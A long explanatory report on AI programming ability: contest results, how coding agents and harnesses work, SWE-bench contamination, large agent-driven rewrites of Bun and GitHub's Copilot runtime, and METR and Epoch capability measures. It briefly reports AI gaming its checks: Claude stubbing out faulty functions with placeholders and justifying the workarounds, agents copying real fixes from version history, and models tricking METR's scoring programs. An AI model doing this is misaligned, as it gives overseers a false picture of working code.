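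OpenAI then gave o3 the same six problems without the procedure. o3 generated 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computing. o3 scored 395.64. It had learned in training to do some of the checking itself. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow brute-force program and compared its results with those of the fast one.

OpenAI concluded that more reinforcement learning had made the hand-built procedure unnecessary. The procedure was unnecessary for this result, but o3 also had much more training than o1-ioi, and OpenAI did not report how o3 would have done with the procedure added. For the Codeforces estimate, OpenAI still used selection, generating 1,162 programs per problem and having a learned scoring function choose ten. On 11 of the problems that o3 solved, ten programs picked at random would probably all have failed.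 For one of these problems, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct.

Later work at the chipmaker NVIDIA suggests that hand-built methods still help, at least with smaller models. Ficek and colleagues started with a 30-billion-parameter model that scored 130 points on the 2025 olympiad with a single answer per problem. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning raised the score to 280, and reinforcement learning raised it to 291. A hand-built procedure called GenCorrect then raised it to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. In each of five rounds, GenCorrect generates up to 200 programs per problem, submits ten that differ from one another, and gives the model their scores before the next round.

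A model that falls well short of a gold medal by itself can therefore win one with a good procedure. The advantage may not last long for a company at the frontier, since OpenAI published o3's result about five months after o1-ioi competed.

### Results at the 2025 and 2026 finals

| Contest | AI system | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final 2025 | OpenAI | 1.65 trillion points, 2nd | 1.81 trillion points |
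| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | gold level, 6th | 1st |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Google | 10 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2026 | OpenAI | 1st | 2nd |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | OpenAI | 5 of 5 problems, 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA | 535.4 of 600 points (unofficial) | 498.27 points |

In the summer of 2025, some people still beat AI systems in programming contests. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won that year's AtCoder heuristic final, beating a custom OpenAI model that ran without human help by about 9.5% after ten hours, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. At the IOI a few weeks later, OpenAI's entry finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. It competed in an online track with the usual time and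 submission limits, and OpenAI used a group of general models instead of training one for the event, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*.

The ICPC finals followed in September. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reported that OpenAI received the problems as a PDF and had five hours, just as the students did. OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems. The human champions, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*.

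Google's system, a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, competed remotely and started ten minutes after the students. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that the system solved eight problems in 45 minutes and would have placed second among the university teams. They add that the ICPC confirmed the submitted solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

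By the 2026 AtCoder finals, the contest was no longer close. OpenAI's system won easily on a heuristic problem that the organizers had picked to favor people. Psyho told Understanding AI that people might have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. The next day the system also won the algorithm division, which OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter a year earlier.

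Two hours into that second win, the system had failed several times on two of the five problems, and it needed about three hours to solve the first of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* quotes Borys Minaiev, an OpenAI researcher and former ICPC world champion, as saying that those two problems were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. He described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small program around it that let it use more computing power and no internet access. OpenAI sponsored the event in both years.

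The 2026 informatics olympiad took place in Tashkent in August. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) gives the winning score among nearly 400 contestants as 498.27. NVIDIA ran its system during the contest, before the problems became public, and scored 37 points more than the winner. The olympiad did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings. NVIDIA later repeated the contest five times with a more general version of its procedure and scored between 495.0 and 545.8, so its system could have scored slightly below the human winner on a different run.

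The 2026 ICPC finals haven't happened yet. The ICPC first scheduled them for November 2026 in Dubai and now gives the dates as 4–9 April 2027.

Models that customers can use have also become very strong at contest problems. Five days after the November Codeforces round, the testers behind 网易's article gave three of these models the problem about the game with pieces. Only one of the round's 519 contestants had solved it, after 109 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program in 12 and a half minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in 15 and a half. Both programs matched a brute-force solution on 10,000 small cases. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no program on its first run. It first tried to write a brute-force checker, but the testers had turned off its tools.

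The test covered only one problem, and the testers didn't submit the programs to Codeforces. The contestants had two hours for this problem and six others. Still, o3 had failed on most problems of comparable difficulty less than two years before.

### Objections to the comparison

A system that makes enough attempts may pass by luck. This was a serious problem in 2024, when o1-ioi needed far more than 50 submissions for a gold-level score, but it matters much less now. At the 2025 ICPC finals, GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems on the first try, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest*. An experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. The eight failed submissions would have added 160 penalty minutes, but OpenAI would still have come first because no other team solved all 12. However, the systems may write and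 discard hundreds of programs before they submit anything, which a person cannot do.

**Computing power.** NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GB300 chips at the 2026 olympiad, and in the last round it generated 1,000 programs per problem. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison did not involve equal resources. But the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls quickly. OpenAI reached gold level at the IOI in August 2025, and by March 2026 *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reported gold-level results on the same olympiad's problems from a model that uses only 3 billion parameters for each token. In October 2026, two commercial models got full marks on Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems, for about $5 to $7 per test. These problems were already public, however, so the models may have benefited from seeing them in training. Live contests avoid this risk,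 but the winning systems there still use a great deal of computing power.

Contest problems often combine well-known techniques, and models can train on far more of them than any student can. NVIDIA collected 22,000. But the live finals use new problems, so memorized answers can't explain the results there. At the 2025 ICPC finals, Gemini solved a problem within half an hour that no human team solved. The task was to find the fastest way to fill reservoirs through a network of ducts, each of which could be open, closed or partly open. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority, computed the best flow for those priorities, and then searched for the priorities under which that flow was most constrained. In the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final, two of the five problems went unsolved by the human contestants. However, even a very original contest problem is guaranteed to have a short solution, and researchers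 and engineers seldom have that guarantee.

**Harder test sets.** *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collected problems from Codeforces, the IOI and the ICPC, and olympiad medalists analyzed the models' failures. Without tools, the best model of mid-2025 solved 53% of the medium problems on the first attempt and none of the hard ones. A year later, Ficek and colleagues measured 83.8% for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. That figure covers all difficulty levels, so it doesn't show how many hard problems the model solved. The 2026 AtCoder final is better evidence that models can now solve very hard problems, at least when they can run code and have several hours.

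### What contests leave out

Contest organizers specify exactly what a program should do. Even heuristic contests, which are more open-ended than most, have an exact scoring formula. At work, a customer may ask for a faster report or a simpler form without knowing precisely what would count as one, so the programmer has to ask questions, notice contradictions and sometimes advise against building what was requested.

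Contestants also start from an empty file, whereas most professional programmers change software that other people wrote, often over many years. A small edit can break a distant part of that software, and there may be few tests to catch the mistake. Somebody then has to maintain the result. Contestants can delete their programs the same day, and they get full marks even if nobody else can understand the code.

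Skill at programming contests overlaps with skill at real software work, but a gain in one doesn't always bring a similar gain in the other. o1-preview was rated 450 points above GPT-4o on Codeforces, enough to finish ahead of it about 93% of the time. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o1-preview's success rate on a set of real software issues was only about 8 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's.

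## From contest problems to whole codebases: coding agents

A model in a chat window can help change an existing program only if someone pastes in the right code, runs the result and reports what happened. A coding agent does these jobs itself. It combines a language model with software that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands until a task is done.

### How an agent works

Programmers call the second program a harness. A model needs one because it can only produce text, as VS Code (2026), the team behind Microsoft's code editor, explains in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code*. The harness turns the text into actions, in a loop:

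1. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, the user's request, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far.
2. The model reasons about what to do next, then writes either a request to use a tool or a final answer.
3. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time or money.

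For most coding work, a model needs only a few tools, which let it search files, read them, replace passages and run commands. Running commands matters most because it lets the model run the program, read any error messages and correct its code, which ChatGPT could not do in 2022.

The model reads the whole record again in every round. If each round adds *m* tokens, then over *n* rounds the model reads

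*m* + 2*m* + … + *nm* = *m* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

If each round adds 2,000 tokens, the record is only 200,000 tokens long after 100 rounds, but the model has read about 10 million tokens in total because it rereads the record each round. To make this affordable, AI companies store, or cache, the computation for the unchanged part of the record and charge less to reuse it.

The record can also outgrow the context window, the most text a model can read at once. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model replaces the record with a summary. If the summary leaves out why an earlier fix failed, the agent may try the same fix again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a newer method, in which the model keeps running notes and can search the full text of earlier context windows for a requirement or test result that the notes missed.

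### One bug fix, and how it can go wrong

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of web pages, outside a web browser. In 2026 it had a bug in the way it read text. One common format, UTF-16, stores text in units of two bytes, and Bun crashed if a piece of such text had an odd number of bytes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes the bug and its fix. An agent that received a report of the crash would typically work like this:

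1. It searches the code for the function that turns stored data into text.
2. It writes a script of a few lines that passes the function an odd number of bytes, runs it and sees the crash.
3. It reads the function and finds a step that groups the bytes in pairs and stops the program if one is left over.
4. It edits the code to drop the leftover byte first.
5. It runs the script again, which now prints the text, and then runs Bun's existing tests in case the change broke something else.
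6. It turns the script into a permanent test and writes a summary for the developers.

An agent that skips the second step can't know whether it fixed the reported problem. It could also stop the crash by returning empty text whenever an error occurs, but the user would then lose the whole text instead of one stray byte.

The right behavior may also be unclear from the bug report. Dropping the leftover byte is reasonable, but so is showing the standard symbol for an unreadable character. Bun's developers dropped it because an earlier version of Bun had done so. An agent that did not look at the earlier version would have to guess.

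Agents also sometimes follow the wording of an instruction but miss its purpose. When Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, wanted a large body of new code to compile (be translated into a runnable program), Anthropic's model Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders. It also wrote long comments justifying its workarounds. Sumner told the agents reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and within a few hours Claude stopped doing both.

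### Several agents at once

A harness can run many loops side by side, each with its own record, but whether this saves time depends on the task. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, argues that an hour of debugging can't usefully be divided among several people, because each action depends on the one before. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and a project of several years nearly always has to be divided. So agents that can manage a week or two of work might complete much larger projects by dividing the work among themselves. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since splitting a six-month project into pieces that need no knowledge of the whole might take two months.

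In a demonstration by OpenAI, an engineer had the company's agent Codex rewrite a tool called Bazel Diff in another programming language. Codex started helper agents, kept a long-running plan and set up a "watchdog" agent to check the work against the requirements.

Agents that share files can interfere with each other's work. About two minutes into one of Sumner's runs, one agent set aside all uncommitted changes in the shared folder, another restored them, and another erased them. He then banned the commands that caused this and split the agents among four separate copies of the code.

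Another advantage of using a separate agent as a reviewer is that it does not start from the reasons that the agent that wrote a change has recorded for why it is right. The reviewer sees only the change and is told to assume it is wrong. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors independently, 9% get past both. Two copies of the same model probably share some blind spots, so the real figure is likely to be higher.

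### SWE-bench

The main test of these skills from 2023 to 2025 was SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. A user who finds a bug opens an issue, and a developer with a fix submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294.

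The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the new tests. A program then runs two groups of tests on the model's version:

- **Fail-to-pass** tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the bug is gone.
- **Pass-to-pass** tests passed both before and after, so they check whether the model broke anything else.

A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

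Claude 2, the best model in the original 2023 results, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program chose some files, and the model had to write the complete fix in one attempt without running anything, so it was not working as an agent. In 2024, researchers at Princeton University gave GPT-4 a harness called SWE-agent, which raised the share it solved from 1.3% to 12.5% with no change to the model.

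In August 2024 OpenAI had 93 programmers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and they flagged 68% for vague issue descriptions, tests that could reject a correct fix, or other serious problems. OpenAI published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. With the same harness, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the Verified tasks, so scores on the two sets are not comparable.

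| Date | Model | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 49.0% |
| December 2024 | o3 (early version) | 71.7% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |

The companies used different harnesses, but the rise is far too large to be explained by that alone. The tasks were fairly small. The programmers who checked them estimated that an experienced developer could finish about nine in ten in less than an hour. Nearly half the tasks came from a single project, the web framework Django.

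### Contamination and flawed tests

SWE-bench is especially prone to contamination because its issues and their fixes were on the public web for years before anyone tested a model on them. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models only the text of an issue and asked which file contained the bug. The best model was right 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified tasks, but at most 53% of the time on issues from projects outside the benchmark. The most likely explanation is that the models remembered the projects, though some of the difference could reflect how famous the projects are. Researchers also found in 2025 that some agents had looked up the real fix in the project's version history, which the test setup had left in place.

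In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, citing two problems. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the human fix or details of the issue word for word for some tasks. OpenAI had also re-examined 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the issue, such as a particular function name. Other tests checked for features that were not requested in the issue.

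That makes about 82 flawed tasks out of 500. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so by late 2025 scores could hardly rise further through sound tasks alone. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. A score above 84% doesn't prove that a model remembered the answers, because it can also pass a flawed test by guessing what the test's writers wanted. But such a score doesn't measure only skill at fixing bugs.

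Even a sound test suite checks only how code behaves, so project maintainers may still reject a fix that passes, for instance because the code is hard to read.

### Harder benchmarks

Scale AI published SWE-bench Pro in September 2025, with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The human-written fixes average 107 lines across about four files. To reduce contamination, Scale AI took some tasks from the private code of startups and the rest from projects whose licenses discourage companies from training on them. GPT-5 had the highest score in the first results, at 23.3%. Seven months later, Anthropic reported 77.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, using a different harness.

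In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute launched Terminal-Bench, which covers more than bug fixing. In each task, the agent gets a command line on an isolated computer and a goal, such as setting up a server or repairing damaged data. A program then checks the computer's final state. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it published scores on the fourth version of Terminal-Bench and on several other coding benchmarks, but not on any version of SWE-bench.

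| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE 1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 (main set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 74.1% | 53.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 67.4% | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 73.7% | 53.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | 69.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 72.7% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% | 73.8% | 43.6% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks second on DeepSWE but a distant last on Terminal-Bench, so a buyer who looked at only one benchmark could easily pick the wrong model. Small differences in score mean little. The top three models on FrontierCode are within 0.2 points of one another, and OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to keep its changes small and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI said the instruction resembled one in its own coding product and was not tuned for the test.

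Readers can't always tell which model produced a benchmark score. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's safety filters screened every prompt sent to Fable 5. In the company's own apps, including its coding agent Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts instead. Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log, so testers who didn't check it could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. On the benchmark ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%.

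MirrorCode, which the research group Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR in 2026, tests agents on much longer tasks. The agent has to rebuild an existing command-line program so that its output exactly matches the original's. It can run the original and see sample tests, but it can't read the original's code. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI guessed that this would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks.

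An agent that can rebuild gotree won't necessarily manage other projects of the same length. Cotra noted in March 2026 that agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler and moved a large game to new code, each of which would take a person weeks or months. All of these tasks have very precise specifications, and Cotra expected agents to manage only much shorter projects when the specification was looser.

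### Bun: 535,000 lines in 11 days

Companies began giving agents work of this kind on their own products in 2026. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language in which developers mostly manage memory by hand. Bun's developers repeatedly had to fix crashes and leaks caused by releasing memory too early, twice or never. Rust, another language, prevents many of these mistakes by refusing to compile the faulty code or by releasing memory automatically.

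Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. None of the code worked at first. After Sumner had the agents reorganize it, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which they used as a to-do list. They then got Bun's basic commands running and worked on the failing tests. Within two days of the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.

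Bun's existing test suite was the main check on the whole port. It is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. On one operating system, the suite makes about 1.39 million checks. Sumner accepted the new code on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six supported platforms and he had confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any.

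The models read about 78 billion tokens, about 92% of them from the cache, and wrote 0.69 billion. At list prices, this would have cost around $165,000. Sumner estimated that the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year, which works out at about $55,000 per engineer-year, not counting his own time. He spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output, and when something went wrong he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He also read a good deal of the code next to the original, but he could not have read all of the million added lines in that time.

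The 11 days ended when the new code replaced the old in Bun's main codebase. In early July, after 11 rounds of security review, Bun was still offering the Rust version as a preview. By then its developers had found and fixed 19 bugs that the rewrite had introduced, including the crash on odd-length text.

Two other bugs got through despite a million checks. In Zig, a certain kind of check always runs. The equivalent in Rust is removed from the version that users receive, along with any work done inside it. The agents translated one such line almost word for word, so a feature that refreshes web pages during development broke for some users, although it worked in the developers' test builds. In the other case, an agent put in a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048, and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000,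 and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

But the new version also fixed 128 bugs and ran 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's tests. Claude Code has used it since June. All of this comes from an employee of the company that sells the model, but Bun's code and change history are public, so outsiders can check much of it.

### GitHub: 800,000 lines in 14 weeks

The runtime of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, is the harness that runs its sessions, tools and calls to models. GitHub wanted other programs to be able to embed the runtime, which was awkward because it was written in TypeScript and needed a large supporting program. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how agents moved it to Rust.

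| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of old code | over 800,000 lines of new code |
| Time | 11 days until merging | about 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI use | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Human part | one engineer supervising | about three weeks of one engineer's time, plus teammates' work |
| Method | everything at once | one component at a time |
| Estimate without AI | three engineers for about a year | a whole team for one or two years |

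Sumner had converted everything at once to avoid writing temporary code to connect the old and new parts. GitHub accepted that extra work so that the rest of the team could keep developing the product. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests over the project, and *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports 135 releases during it. If a new component failed, the developers had only a limited change to search for the cause.

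The main quality check was again an existing set of tests. GitHub ran its end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program as a user would, against the replacement code throughout (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). For the component that manages sessions, Toub ran 15 agent sessions in parallel, each on its own copy of the code.

GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. He notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each, so tests and automated reviews had to catch most mistakes.

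In GitHub's own measurements, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when it ran as a separate program and 6 to 21 times as fast when it ran inside another program. In early October, users still had to switch on the option to run it inside another program.

### Why rewriting suits agents

When a written specification leaves a question open, such as what should happen to a leftover byte, an agent can usually find the answer by running the existing program. The main design decisions are already made, and the division into files gives a natural way to split the work. The tests give each agent a quick and fairly reliable signal of progress, much like the automatic checks used to train reasoning models.

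The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how rewrites by hand typically overrun because developers keep adding features to the old program and the new one has to catch up. An estimate of nine months can turn into more than two years. Finishing a rewrite in 11 days also avoids this problem, because the old program hardly changes in that time.

These advantages shrink when the tests are thin or when important facts about the program are not in its code. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, points out that in old systems, other teams often depend on behavior that nobody wrote down. An agent may remove such behavior without failing any test. Where the old tests don't carry over, developers need some other measure of success. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, had a model translate a coding agent from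 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, with public agent benchmarks as the target. The drop in size also shows why lines of code can be a poor measure of how much an agent has achieved.

Agents can build large programs without an original to copy. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a product of about a million lines that Codex wrote from an empty folder. Three engineers directed the work over five months, whereas one engineer supervised the Bun rewrite for 11 days. The projects are too different to compare strictly, and the Bun rewrite came later and used a much newer model. But engineers on a new product also have to decide what it should do, and they can't use a test suite to check whether they chose well.

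Published rewrites are probably more successful than average, because companies seldom write about the ones they abandon. OpenAI's internal benchmark of database migrations, another kind of conversion work, is less selective. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9% on it, up from 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

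## Measuring how fast capabilities rise

Benchmarks for coding agents rarely stay useful long enough to show a trend over several years. SWE-bench Verified was nearly saturated within 20 months. Two research groups have built scales that are meant to last longer. METR measures a model by how long the tasks it can do would take a human, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index.

### METR's time horizon, step by step

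METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. For its estimates in the first half of 2026, METR used 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure below, and Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) provides some of the details.

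1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average, and a task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Times of one hour and four hours, for example, give two hours.
2. It puts the model in a harness with tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program, and rescore them.
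3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and does the same for 80%.

The curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success, *t* is the human time in minutes, and log is the natural logarithm. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means its chances fall faster as tasks get longer. At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are 4 and their logarithm is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

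Suppose a model has α = 4.85 and β = 0.693. Its 50% horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes. With this β, each doubling of the task length halves the odds of success:

| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 32 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 128 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 512 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The 80% horizon is 32 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which this model reaches only on tasks of about 1.3 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be much larger than in this example. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%.

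A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a certain length often succeeds every time on some of them and fails every time on others. METR found that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed. This would have happened only about 60% of the time if the runs had been independent, with the success rates predicted by the fitted curves. The time a task takes a person is therefore an incomplete guide to whether a model can do it, and a model that fails a task will often fail again on a rerun.

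### Doubling times from 2019 to 2026

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. It estimated that GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, about an hour. Across the models in between, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another update published in November 2026, used new, harder tasks and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

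If a horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | public models, on new tasks | 3.6 months | 10 times |

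Growth since about 2024 has clearly been faster than the old seven-month trend, but it's less clear whether it is still speeding up. The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR reported in January for models since 2024.

Some of the difference between these estimates comes from the tasks. For models released since 2023, METR's first set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days (uncertainty range 129 to 211), and the enlarged set gave 131 days (107 to 161). The two ranges overlap a good deal. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the time-horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the one for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

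Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. A rise from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. That is reasonably close to METR's own figure, given that the start and end points come from different tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is a stronger claim than METR's, which is for about three and a half eight-hour days and success only half the time.

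The method doesn't require the horizon to grow exponentially. METR calculated each horizon without using the model's release date, then compared several trend lines. For models up to March 2025, an exponential fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity at a fixed date. METR also considered an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off. But the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so without any sign of slowing, the data couldn't show where it would level off.

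### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs no human times. Epoch AI takes scores from many benchmarks and looks for the set of model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best explains them all. For each benchmark, roughly:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope *s* is how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates the values for all models and benchmarks together.

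The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model, A, and a newer one, B, both took a test in 2023, and B and the latest model, C, both took a harder test in 2026. B's two scores show how much harder the second test is, which puts A and C on the same scale.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50% and one at 160 scores 73%. A model at 174 scores 92%, and another ten points of capability would raise that only to 97%. This flattening near 100% is called saturation, and it is why Epoch AI has to keep adding harder benchmarks.

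Epoch AI arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the scale, which has no maximum. In principle, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get a rating, and that rating can later shift slightly because Epoch AI recalculates every model's rating with each new result.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The five-point gain equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate. The record was above the trend for reasoning models before Astra, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point. Hong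 (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, lists Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released eight days later, at the top of the index.

Small gaps between models are uncertain. Epoch AI recently changed its statistical method so that it could estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. It now gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

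The index and the time horizon imply fairly similar rates of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures depend a good deal on coding and other work that a computer can check. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models no external tools, although there was too little early data to rule one out. AI companies have directed much of their reinforcement learning at programming and mathematics, so progress in other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

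An index also has the faults of the benchmarks in it. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests, and they can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI reduces the effect of selective publication by running some tests itself and collecting other results from independent leaderboards, but it can't remove the effect of tuning. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, these models are further behind the leading closed ones than their index scores show. A model that is excellent in one field and mediocre elsewhere may also get a low rating, because the index combines its results into a single number.

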